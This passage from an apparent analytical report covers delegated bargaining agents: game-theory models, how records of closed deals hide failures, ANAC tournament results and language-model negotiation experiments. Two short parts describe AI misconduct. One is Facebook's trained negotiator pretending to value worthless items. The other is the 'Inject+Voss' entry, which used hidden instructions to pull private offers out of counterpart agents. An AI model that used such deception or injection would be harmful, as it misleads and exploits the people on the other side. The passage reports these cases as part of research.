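This is the same prisoner's dilemma as with tough agents, and each owner ends up with $72 instead of $100. The firms' customers benefit because the price falls from $20 to $16, whereas nobody gains when a car sale falls through.

The result reverses if the firms sell different products and compete on price. A rival then responds to a higher price by raising its own, so owners discourage their managers from chasing sales, and both firms earn more. Delegation therefore favours behaviour that leads the other side to respond helpfully, and tough behaviour does not always do that.

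The owners' plan works only if the rival's manager knows about the bonus, just as secret instructions can't win a concession from a supplier. Fershtman and Judd expect managers to learn each other's incentives by competing repeatedly. They also note that managers could propose their own incentives and let the owners choose, and the outcome would be the same if enough managers competed for the job. Vendors who offer agents with different levels of toughness are in a similar position to these managers, so a client can delegate strategically by choosing among the agents.

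With many firms in the market, the distortion fades and managers go back to maximising profit. This is only limited reassurance about bargaining, because a negotiation over a car still has two sides, however many cars are for sale.

A mistaken belief can also make a representative useful. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, modelled two funds that trade on private information. An overconfident trader can earn more than a rational opponent, and more than it would earn if it were rational. The overconfidence works as a commitment, much like the sales bonus. In some versions of the model, both funds hire overconfident managers and face a prisoner's dilemma. By the same logic, a negotiation agent that sincerely overestimated how badly suppliers needed its client's business could be more profitable than an accurate one, provided that suppliers could tell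 it believed this.

### When both sides send a representative

Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, applied delegation to bargaining. Two parties choose their negotiators at the same time, and the negotiators then settle the terms. In the main case, each party sends someone whose tastes differ from its own, unless the two parties have identical tastes. One party may gain from this at the other's expense, but often both lose. According to Segendorff (1998), in *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation*, they never both gain compared with negotiating in person.

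In Segendorff's own model, the damage depends on what the agents may do if the talks fail. Two countries each divide their resources between something that benefits only themselves, such as health care, and something that benefits both, such as cutting carbon emissions. A decision-maker in each country, the principal, appoints an agent to negotiate how much each country will contribute to the shared good. In one version, the principals take back control if the talks fail. In the other, each agent then decides its own country's contribution.

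In his numerical example with two identical countries, the results are:

| Who negotiates, and who decides if the talks fail | Resources each country puts into the shared good | Payoff to each principal |
|---|---|---|
| The principals do both | 90% | 1.340 |
| Agents negotiate, principals decide | 86% | 1.327 |
| Nobody negotiates | 80% | 1.278 |
| Agents do both | 75% | 1.223 |

Both principals appoint agents who care less about the shared good than they do. If such an agent also controls what happens when negotiations fail, the other side has more to fear from failure and concedes more. When both principals give their agents this control, they end up worse off than if they had never negotiated. If the principals keep this control themselves, they still get about four fifths of what they would have gained by negotiating in person.

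The talks in this model always succeed, so the whole loss comes from worse agreements. A client that counted only breakdowns would miss it.

In the later chapter of the thesis, the principals choose how much power to give their agents, and they give them all of it. A retailer makes a similar choice when it decides whether its negotiation agent may also cancel orders or switch suppliers after a failed negotiation. Segendorff acknowledges that his results depend on the form of preferences he assumed, and a contract for shopping carts is not a shared good like a stable climate. But the model gives a reason to expect that strategic clients would give their agents more authority than is good for the clients as a group.

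### What a record of closed deals hides

Most clients probably don't reason like Segendorff's principals. A car buyer is more likely to look at how much an agent has saved other people. CarEdge's founder, for example, described its users' savings as an amount per purchase. A figure like that leaves out negotiations that didn't lead to a purchase.

In the earlier market where stubborn agents demand 0.7 of the pie and breakdowns carry no extra penalty, both types earn an average of 0.42 per negotiation once 40% of agents are stubborn. A flexible agent closes all of its negotiations, but a stubborn agent closes only the 60% in which it meets a flexible one. If each vendor reports its average gain per closed deal, the stubborn agent's figure is 0.70 and the flexible agent's is 0.42, so the stubborn product looks two thirds better even though both earn the same per negotiation.

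The comparison becomes more misleading as stubborn agents spread:

| Share of agents that are stubborn | Earned per negotiation: stubborn / flexible | Earned per closed deal: stubborn / flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.63 / 0.48 | 0.70 / 0.48 |
| 40% | 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.70 / 0.42 |
| 70% | 0.21 / 0.36 | 0.70 / 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.07 / 0.32 | 0.70 / 0.32 |

A stubborn agent either gets 0.70 or closes no deal, so its result per closed deal never gets worse. Flexible agents' results decline because they close more and more deals on bad terms. If clients chose only by results per closed deal, stubborn agents would keep gaining users until almost no negotiations succeeded.

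Hiding only some of the failures also does harm. If clients learn of only half the failed negotiations, stubborn and flexible agents appear to do equally well when about 64% of agents are stubborn. Around 41% of meetings then break down, compared with 16% if clients learn of every failure. At that point, stubborn agents actually earn 0.25 and flexible ones 0.37.

Records have the same effect on agents that bargain but act tough. In the earlier car example, two agents with a toughness of $1,000 earned $750 per negotiation and closed half of their sales, so they would report $1,500 per completed sale. Two unbiased agents would report $1,000. The tough agents lose the sales with the smallest surplus, which raises the average for the sales they complete. If clients judged agents by earnings per completed sale, extra toughness would always improve an agent's record as long as the agent still closed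 a sale occasionally.

A client's own experience favours flexible agents, because a collapsed negotiation is easier to notice than a poor deal. Someone whose car purchase has collapsed knows it and may try another agent. In the market above, 40% of a stubborn agent's negotiations collapse, and none of a flexible agent's do. But a flexible agent's client who gets 0.3 of the pie may not know that 0.5 was possible. Users in Project Deal, an experiment in which language-model agents traded for people, did not notice when they got worse deals.

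### How many negotiations does a fair comparison take?

Even complete records are hard to compare, because each result depends partly on luck. Suppose one agent truly earns 0.02 more of the pie per negotiation than another, or $40 on the used car. Suppose also that results have a standard deviation (a measure of how far they typically fall from the average) of 0.25, which is close to the typical spread in the market above.

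A client wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. The number of negotiations needed with each agent is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.02² = 2,450

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a difference five times as large would take about 100 negotiations per agent, and detecting a difference half as large would take 9,800. CarEdge's roughly 2,500 users would barely be enough for one of the two agents. A large retailer could collect enough results by assigning suppliers to two agents at random and counting every failure, as long as neither vendor changed its software during the test.

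Noise therefore matters most once the market is close to settling. Stubborn agents earn 0.15 more than flexible ones when they make up 10% of the market, a difference clients could detect in about 45 negotiations per agent, but only 0.02 more when they make up 36%. Selection can therefore fill much of the market with stubborn agents quickly, then take a long time to correct an overshoot.

Luck also favours stubborn agents if clients pick whichever agent has the best record. A stubborn agent's results vary more, because it gets either 0.7 or nothing, while a flexible agent gets 0.5 or 0.3. Suppose ten vendors of each type publish their average result from 100 negotiations, including failures. If every agent's true average is 0.42, the best stubborn record will be about 0.47 and the best flexible one about 0.44. The agent with the best record will almost always be stubborn. The one with the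 worst record probably will be too, but this won't affect the choice of a client who looks only at the best.

### What happens when people bargain hard?

*Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of negotiations in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hard bargainers got better economic results on average, and soft bargainers got better social results, meaning how people felt about the negotiation or each other. The economic finding is based on 135 comparisons and the social finding on 30. More than 7,000 people took part in the experiments, according to *Negotiation strategies*, a trade-press article about the research.

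Hard bargainers did best when the two sides could see each other, when the opponent was male, when negotiators were told to maximise their own result, and when the hard bargainers knew the range of possible deals. Hüffmeier suggested in the trade-press article that dominance is probably easier to signal in person. A software agent that sends emails lacks that advantage. Soft bargainers did best when they accurately matched the other side's concessions, which a stubborn agent by definition never does.

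Hüffmeier and colleagues expected soft bargaining to do better than hard bargaining when a negotiation was likely to fail and failure meant a large loss, but it did not. This doesn't necessarily contradict the two-type market, where large losses from breakdowns make stubborn agents rarer but a lone stubborn agent still does well.

A bigger problem is that negotiation research, like a vendor's record, often leaves out negotiations that ended without a deal. Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues (2025), in *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, point out that earlier studies of first offers often did this, which may have exaggerated the benefits of aiming high. They combined 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Compared with moderate first offers, ambitious ones improved the terms of completed deals by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect, but also led to fewer deals, by 0.42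 standard deviations. The researchers had 187 measurements of the effect on terms but only 13 of the effect on whether a deal was reached.

Two further experiments with 2,121 people found the same benefits and harms, and traced the failed negotiations to anger. Both effects were smaller in negotiations over several issues. Whether an ambitious first offer is worthwhile also depends on how much a failed deal would have been worth, so we can't work it out from the sizes of the two effects alone. Making an ambitious first offer is also not the same as negotiating stubbornly.

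Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, tested something closer to a stubborn agent. Participants negotiated with someone who secretly worked for the researchers and followed a set pattern of concessions. Small concessions made a breakdown more likely, whereas a flexible agent in Ellingsen's model would have taken the poor deal. This was mainly because participants were getting less, rather than because their opponent had failed to return a favour. They became angry and blamed their opponent's character or unwillingness to agree.

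Mertes and colleagues add that negotiations typically break down less often in laboratories than in real life, partly because some experimenters penalise breakdowns or strongly hint that participants should agree. Laboratory results may therefore make hard bargaining look more effective than it is in practice.

Some of the benefit attributed to toughness may also come from tone. *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* compared warm and tough messages with the same first offer and found that tough negotiators got better economic results. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), the researchers contacted iPhone sellers on Craigslist and got larger discounts with firm messages than with friendly ones. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, warm buyers paid about 15% more.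 A vendor could give its agent a firm tone without making it refuse any worthwhile deal, so a client who sees blunt messages and good prices might credit stubbornness for a result that came from tone.

### Do clients get more from tough lawyers?

Lawyers are the closest human equivalent of a negotiation agent, because clients have long hired them to bargain. In a study from the late 1970s and early 1980s, the law professor Gerald Williams asked lawyers about the people they negotiated with. The lawyers considered 65% of these people cooperative and 24% competitive, according to Mondaq's *A Primer on Successful Negotiation*. If toughness clearly won clients, we might expect a larger competitive share.

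Schneider (2002), in *Shattering Negotiation Myths*, also asked lawyers to rate the style and effectiveness of other lawyers. They rated problem-solvers and those who were both assertive and empathetic as highly effective. The negotiators they rated ineffective were more likely to be stubborn, arrogant and egotistical. They rated adversarial negotiators even lower if they were also unethical.

These ratings are evidence about lawyers' reputations among other lawyers more than about the money they win. A lawyer who had to accept 30% of the surplus from an immovable opponent may well call that opponent ineffective, but the opponent's client, who got the other 70%, might disagree. The ratings do have an advantage over a record of closed deals, because lawyers also remember the cases that a stubborn opponent prevented from settling.

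Adversarial lawyers also survive in family law, where they seem least useful because divorced parents may have to deal with each other for years. *What Family Lawyers are Really Doing When They Negotiate* (Schneider, 2006) found that family lawyers appear to be more adversarial than other lawyers. Clients may be part of the reason. Robert Mnookin, who chaired Harvard Law School's negotiation programme, said in the school's *Bargain Hunting* that clients sometimes egg on ineffective negotiators who use hard-bargaining tactics, with disastrous results. Such clients may be choosing lawyers who share their anger, with little regard for results.

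Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, looked at outcomes instead of opinions. Their main evidence comes from New Jersey wage disputes that went to final-offer arbitration, where the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer. Hiring a lawyer helped a side whose opponent had none. When both sides hired one, the advantages largely cancelled out, but both still had to pay. They found similar incentives in other disputes, including those over dismissals and child custody.

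The lawyers in these disputes may have produced this result through skilled argument rather than stubbornness. Arbitration always ends in a decision, so the data cannot show whether lawyers cause negotiations to break down. The two sides also chose whether to hire a lawyer, so cases with and without lawyers may have differed in other ways.

A client who studied such results would still see a good reason to hire a lawyer, because people without a lawyer do worse against people with one. The loss from everybody hiring one is harder to find in the records, because once nearly every dispute has a lawyer on each side, few cases show how two unrepresented sides would have done. Clients of negotiation agents would have the same difficulty if almost every agent were tough.

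## What has won when negotiation programs were selected by score?

Researchers who run tournaments of negotiation programs can pair any two programs, count every failure and repeat the match as often as they like, which nobody can do with legal disputes.

The best-known tournament is the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) describes the 2011 contest. Eighteen teams each entered a program, and the eight with the best average scores went on to a final. The programs negotiated in pairs over packages with several parts, such as the brand, hard disk and monitor of a laptop. Each program knew how much its own side valued every possible deal, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not how much the other side did. The two took turns making offers until one accepted or three minutes ran out. If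 they failed to agree, both scored 0. A program's result was its average score over all its negotiations, including the failures.

The disagreement cost, c, was therefore zero, but in four of the final's eight scenarios, deals lost value over time. The rules multiplied a deal's value by dᵗ, where d is a number between 0 and 1, and t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. In the laptop scenario, d was 0.424, so a deal worth 0.9 at the start was worth 0.59 halfway through and 0.38 at the deadline.

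### How HardHeaded won in 2011

The winner was HardHeaded, a program from Delft University of Technology that lowered its demands on a schedule its designers had fixed in advance. In scenarios where delay reduced the value of a deal, it held firm at first and conceded faster after a certain time. HardHeaded comes close to being a stubborn agent because, although it eventually lowered its demands, nothing the counterpart did could change the schedule.

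It also had some negotiating skill. It tracked which options the counterpart asked for most often, and when several packages were about equally good for its own side, it offered the one the counterpart would probably like best.

Baarslag and colleagues measured how far each finalist conceded. A program scores 0 if it never asks for less than its own best outcome, and 1 if it offers the counterpart's best outcome. They tested each finalist against one simple program that conceded steadily and another that never conceded.

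| Program and place in the final | Average score in the final | Concession to the steady conceder | Concession to the program that never concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded (1st) | 0.749 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Gahboninho (2nd) | 0.740 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| IAMhaggler2011 (3rd) | 0.686 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat (7th) | 0.678 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| ValueModelAgent (8th) | 0.617 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

HardHeaded conceded less to the steady conceder than any other finalist did. Its two concession figures differ a lot for a program with a fixed schedule, presumably because a conceding counterpart ends the talks before the schedule has dropped far.

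Against the steady conceder, programs that gave up less scored more, and their concessions explained 86% of the variation in scores. Against the program that never conceded, those that gave up more tended to score slightly more, but concessions explained only 20% of the variation.

### Where toughness paid and where it failed

ValueModelAgent, which came last, was tough in a different way. It never accepted an offer worth less than 0.7 to its own side, however little time was left. This worked well in six of the eight scenarios, where it averaged 0.79, just behind HardHeaded's 0.80 and ahead of every other agent.

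In the other two scenarios, the two sides' interests clashed much more. One of them, Nice or Die, had only three possible deals. Either both sides got 0.3, or one got 1 and the other got 0.16. A program that won't accept 0.3 needs its counterpart to settle for 0.16. ValueModelAgent averaged 0.14 in Nice or Die and 0.04 in Energy, a negotiation over electricity use. HardHeaded averaged 0.57 and 0.64, respectively. Baarslag and colleagues don't report how many negotiations ended in a deal, but ValueModelAgent's scores are so low that most of its negotiations in these two scenarios probably failed.

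HardHeaded finished first and ValueModelAgent last because HardHeaded would eventually lower its demands, while ValueModelAgent would not go below a minimum. When the surplus was large, both got good deals.

HardHeaded also did worse when deals lost value with time. Across the four scenarios with this penalty, it came third with an average of 0.74, while the more accommodating IAMhaggler2011 had the highest average, 0.75. In the four scenarios without the penalty, HardHeaded averaged 0.76 and IAMhaggler2011 only 0.62. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because the two scenarios where it was heaviest also had few possible deals and little conflict between the sides.

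The ranking also depended on the opponents. In the qualifying round, with all 18 programs, Gahboninho outscored HardHeaded by 0.756 to 0.708. Baarslag and colleagues think Gahboninho benefited from the weaker programs, which didn't reach the final. However, the scenarios also changed between the rounds, and the finalists had two weeks to improve their programs.

### What happened when entrants could switch programs

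The competition never made a program negotiate with a copy of itself. HardHeaded's winning score therefore leaves out matches between two stubborn agents, which matter most to the theory. Baarslag and colleagues later ran these matches, and HardHeaded averaged 0.576 against itself. In the Energy scenario, two copies never reached a deal.

Their average scores can replace the invented numbers in the earlier market with two types:

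| | Against HardHeaded | Against IAMhaggler2011 |
|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded earns | 0.576 | 0.913 |
| IAMhaggler2011 earns | 0.611 | 0.776 |

Against HardHeaded, IAMhaggler2011 scores higher than another copy of HardHeaded would, and the reverse is also true. If clients switched to whichever of the two earned more, about 80% of them would end up using HardHeaded. Both programs would then average 0.64, compared with 0.78 if everybody used IAMhaggler2011. These numbers come from real programs, and they lead to the same result as the earlier model.

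Baarslag and colleagues did a similar analysis for whole tournaments with eight entrants. They checked whether any entrant could score more by replacing its program with another finalist's, made the most profitable switch, and repeated this until no entrant could gain by switching.

When entrants could choose only among the top three programs, there were two stable outcomes. In one, six entrants used HardHeaded and two used IAMhaggler2011, close to the 80% above. But only 8% of possible starting line-ups led to that outcome, while the other 92% led to everyone using Gahboninho.

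With all eight programs available, the outcome with six HardHeadeds was no longer stable, because TheNegotiator, which holds out for most of the three minutes and then gives in, could enter and earn more. From 37% of the starting line-ups, entrants settled on seven Gahboninhos and one Nice Tit-for-Tat. From the rest, they kept switching in a cycle, and HardHeaded scored the highest at every point in it.

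Gahboninho, the program that lasted best, begins by testing whether its counterpart adapts. If it does, Gahboninho concedes almost nothing. If the counterpart is tougher than Gahboninho, Gahboninho gives way to avoid a breakdown. This makes it neither stubborn nor generous. The flexible agents in Ellingsen's model also give way to stubborn ones, but they split the pie evenly with each other. Gahboninho tries to exploit any counterpart that will let it, yet two copies negotiating with each other still averaged 0.71.

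In the Energy scenario alone, every starting line-up ended with seven entrants using Gahboninho and one using HardHeaded. The HardHeaded entrant scored the most, but a second entrant would have lowered its own score by switching to HardHeaded. Baarslag and colleagues compare this to the Hawk-Dove game. In the Grocery scenario, where many possible deals were bad for both sides, 54% of line-ups ended with every entrant using IAMhaggler2011. Tough programs did less well there because they were less likely to find the deals that suited both sides.

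### Did later winners stay tough?

Winners in other years seem to have adapted more to their opponents. Agent K, which won in 2010, based its demands on what it expected its opponent to offer later. Its designers entered it again in 2011, and it effectively tied with three other agents for fourth place.

Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues (2015) report in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015* that more adaptive agents entered every year. CUHKAgent, the winner in 2012, tried to make offers that its counterpart would accept while avoiding exploitation. They conclude that no strategy is best in every scenario, but also that "it does not pay to be too nice", because uncooperative programs exploit nice ones. They link this to the programs' lack of human emotions, such as the anger that leads people to walk away from aggressive offers.

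The review doesn't report how much the winners after 2011 conceded, so we can't tell from it whether they were harder or softer than HardHeaded. It's also risky to conclude much from any one year's ranking. *A Baseline for Non Linear Bilateral Negotiations* reports that DoNA, the runner-up in 2014, did worse than every other agent in a second experiment with fewer opponents and more varied scenarios.

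### Training a negotiator to maximise its own score

Tournaments select among finished programs, but training can also favour high scores by repeatedly changing a single program in whatever direction raises its score. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained small language models this way at Facebook.

Two negotiators had to divide a few books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each of them, but they valued the individual items differently, and neither could see the other's values. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent messages but was too willing to compromise.

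They then tried two improvements. The first was reinforcement learning. The model practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model, and training made the choices that led to high scores more likely. The second was planning. Before sending a message, the model simulated how the conversation might continue after each of ten candidates, then chose the one with the best expected score.

With both improvements, the model beat the imitation model by 8.3 points to 4.2, and they reached a deal 94% of the time. People were much less willing to go along with it:

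| Model | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal | Points per closed deal: model / person | Points per negotiation: model / person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77% | 6.2 / 7.6 | 4.7 / 5.8 |
| With reinforcement learning | 67% | 6.4 / 7.5 | 4.3 / 5.0 |
| With planning | 72% | 7.1 / 7.4 | 5.2 / 5.4 |
| With both | 57% | 8.0 / 7.1 | 4.6 / 4.2 |

A client who compared only closed deals would choose the model with both improvements, which averaged 8.0 points per deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model. But it failed to reach a deal so often that its average across all negotiations was about the same as the imitation model's, and the people it faced scored much less than those who faced the imitation model. It still scored more than its human opponents, so a contest that rewarded beating the other side would have favoured it.

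The model with both improvements became better at finding good divisions, as well as harder to reach a deal with. Of the deals it reached, 82% left no way to make one side better off without hurting the other, compared with 66% for the imitation model. It also learned to pretend to want items that were worthless to it, so that it could give them up later as a concession. Planning alone gave the best result per negotiation, with fewer failures than either version that used reinforcement learning.

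The choice of training partner probably explains much of the difference between the two sets of results. The imitation model conceded easily and never changed, so training rewarded demands that people would later reject. Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because the two models drifted away from human language when both were learning. The trained model therefore never faced an opponent that had become as tough as itself, and meeting such opponents is what limits toughness in the market with two types. The people might also have had little reason to accept a poor deal. When the researchers collected their original data, they paid people 15 cents per negotiation, plus 5 cents for a maximum score.

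### Do newer language models harden when they learn from results?

The evidence on newer models is thinner and does not show the same shift toward stubbornness. In the 2026 study of bargaining with and without a monopoly seller, Oh and colleagues also gave language-model buyers feedback on their results and trained some of them on dialogues that people had rated. They report that both methods improved the models' bargaining and raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

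The score they used helps to explain this. It adds together three parts, each worth about 1 point at most:

- how much of the possible gain the buyer captures;
- how far the buyer brings the price down from the seller's first offer;
- how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted.

Oh and colleagues chose the weights to fit people's judgements about which of two negotiations had gone better. The third part has a weight of 1.10 out of a total of 3, so a buyer who gets the right camera at the highest price it was willing to pay earns more than a third of the maximum score, while one who walks away has no purchase to score. The scoring in effect penalises every breakdown, and the earlier models predict less toughness when that penalty is larger.

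The feedback therefore did not select for money alone, and the buyers didn't compete for users. A vendor that trained its agents only on savings in completed purchases would be closer to Facebook's experiment, except that Facebook's model also received a score of zero for failed deals, which the vendor's training would leave out.

### How a tournament differs from a market

In a tournament, each program negotiates with every other program the same number of times, however well it does. In a market, a successful agent gains users, so it meets copies of itself more often. HardHeaded earned 0.749 as one of eight different programs. If everyone had used it, they would have averaged 0.576, and a single user of TheNegotiator among them would have earned 0.651.

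Programs in the 2011 contest also couldn't build a reputation, because the organisers started a new copy for every negotiation and the rules forbade saving anything from earlier ones. Counterparts had to discover HardHeaded's toughness from its offers each time, but they had a good chance of doing so because two programs could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes. A supplier who exchanges six emails with a purchasing agent learns far less, so toughness might fail more often in such short exchanges. Later contests relaxed the ban on saving information, and in 2021 and 2022 the organisers asked for agents that could learn how the other entrants behaved.

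Finally, the organisers scored every failed negotiation as zero, which lowered the averages of programs like ValueModelAgent. Clients who see only completed deals would miss those zeros. In the Nice or Die scenario, ValueModelAgent accepted only deals worth 1 to its own side, so a record of the offers it accepted there would look perfect.

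## What do tough instructions do for language-model agents?

HardHeaded was tough because its designers wrote a concession schedule into its code. A language model has no such schedule. Its client or vendor describes in ordinary words how hard it should bargain, and those instructions may change its demands, change its tone, or have no effect.

### A marketplace run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to real commerce than most experiments, because people handed over their own belongings at the end. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then advertised and haggled on the company's Slack. The employees could not step in or approve deals.

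Anthropic ran four copies of this market simultaneously. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees learned only after a survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Its agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

A better model helped. In the mixed markets, employees completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

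To study instructions, Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark the employees who had asked for aggressive bargaining. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for each item they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic took those prices into account, little of the advantage remained:

| | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions instead of others |
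|---|---|---|
| Price a seller received | $2.68 more | about $1 more (not significant) |
| Price a buyer paid | $2.45 less | $0.56 more (not significant) |
| Chance that an item sold | 7 points higher (not significant) | 5 points higher (not significant) |

The average price was about $20, so the better model was worth 12 to 13% of the price on either side of a sale.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

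A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. Anthropic's published figures imply a standard error of about $2 for aggressive buyers, so the data fit anything from a saving of about $3.30 per item to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by using Opus instead of Haiku, so aggressive instructions to buyers could be useless or could save as much as the better model did.

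The comparison between models is also more reliable than the comparison between instructions, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but the employees chose their own instructions. People who ask for aggressive bargaining may own different things or be less eager to part with them.

Adjusting for asking prices can also hide toughness that comes from the prices a seller sets. The adjusted comparison measures where the sale price fell between the seller's asking price and the lowest price the seller would accept. Suppose a car seller who needs $8,000 tells the agent that the minimum is $8,600 and raises the asking price to match. The agent is now tougher by $600, but the comparison treats the inflated numbers as the seller's real ones. It mostly measures what an aggressive manner adds once the numbers are fixed. The unadjusted $6 isn't a good estimate of the gain from toughness either,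 because a higher asking price may just mean a better item.

The market was also friendly and low-stakes. The participants were colleagues, and one of them wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". If an agent failed to agree on an item, this did it little harm, because there were more than 500 items on offer and it could move on to another.

Employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. If clients don't notice a difference of an eighth of the price, they are unlikely to notice the smaller gain that a tough instruction might bring. To detect it, they would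 need records of a great many negotiations.

### Trading books with different instructions

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books, so the researchers could score how well their agent had represented them.

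Afterwards, Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and different instructions. The model again made more difference to an agent's results than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal because the researchers varied the instructions instead of comparing people who had chosen different ones.

The experiment also suggests that toughness is of limited use when an agent doesn't know what its client wants, since holding out for the wrong book does the client no good. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its client's on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, where guessing would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their clients, not because they traded badly.

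### Warmth and dominance in 180,000 negotiations

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote the instructions for negotiation agents. An early version of the study covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000 negotiations. All the agents ran on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other. The three scenarios were a chair sale, a tenancy and a job offer. The last two involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

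Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests. In the scenarios with several issues, the scores went with these results:

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deals reached | more | no significant difference |
| Points earned, counting failed negotiations | more | no significant difference |
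| Points earned per closed deal | fewer | more |
| Value created per closed deal, for both sides together | no significant difference | less |

Warm agents did well because they reached more deals, though on worse terms. Dominant agents got better terms, but this didn't produce a significant gain across all their negotiations. A client would prefer the dominant agents after seeing only closed deals, but the warm ones after seeing every negotiation.

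One entry, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed value, created value for both sides and left a good impression. An agent's tone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will demand.

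Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its objectives, how important each issue was and when it should walk away. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. But the overall ranking also counted the impression an agent left on its counterpart, which a client who chooses an agent for its financial results might ignore.

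The agent that claimed the most value was "Inject+Voss", which used hidden instructions to extract private information. It asked counterparts to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final one, and assured them it wouldn't see the answer. When a counterpart later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, the agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Counterparts gave it some of the worst ratings in the competition.

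Inject+Voss bargained hard but wasn't stubborn, because it based its demands on what the counterpart had disclosed and profited from that information. Its creator worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations, so at least one person in the industry already knew of a more profitable method than ruthlessness.

These results from Vaccaro and colleagues are correlations. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written clearer ones, so the results don't show what would happen if someone made the same instructions more dominant and changed nothing else. The findings also depend on GPT-4o-mini as the counterpart and on a standard instruction that reminded every agent it could walk away.

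### Would a newer model walk away?

GPT-4o-mini is unusually bad at closing deals in at least one other test. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a price in TERMS-Bench, the simulation whose counterpart leaves only when an offer is worse for it than no deal. GPT-4o-mini closed 52% of the deals that could have benefited both sides. The other twelve each closed more than 90%.

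Newer models may therefore tolerate demands that made GPT-4o-mini walk away. Suppose an ordinary agent gets half of the surplus in each deal and reaches a deal in 98% of negotiations, so it averages 49% of the surplus per negotiation. A tougher agent that gets 60% per deal does better if it reaches a deal in more than about 82% of negotiations. Its client would earn less than the ordinary agent's client against counterparts that often walk away, and more against ones that accept almost any deal that is better than nothing.

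This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini was one of three older or smaller models that together reached agreement in 97% of the supply-chain negotiations run by Liang and Xu. Whether a model walks away seems to depend on both the model and the set-up.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three simple programs that ignored what the counterpart did. With each offer, such a program moved a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards its client's limit. The slowest moved 1% each time, so after ten offers it would have covered less than a tenth of the distance. These programs are the nearest thing in the test to stubborn agents, and they can be set beside some of the language models:

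| Agent | Worthwhile deals closed | Share of surplus per closed deal | Share of surplus per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes 1% per offer | 92.2% | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| Concedes 10% per offer | 94.5% | 0.307 | 0.290 |
| Concedes 30% per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |

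The slowest program closed fewer deals than the other two and got less from those it closed. In the market with two types, by contrast, a stubborn agent got good terms whenever it reached a deal.

The simulated counterpart's rules probably explain the difference. The counterpart can accept only an offer that leaves it at least as well off as no deal, and a program that hardly moves from an extreme opening may never make such an offer. Most of that program's deals presumably come from accepting whatever the counterpart proposes. Holding firm helps only at a price the other side could accept, and it takes a capable agent to find that price. Agents with fixed demands had the same trouble earlier when the amount to be divided varied.

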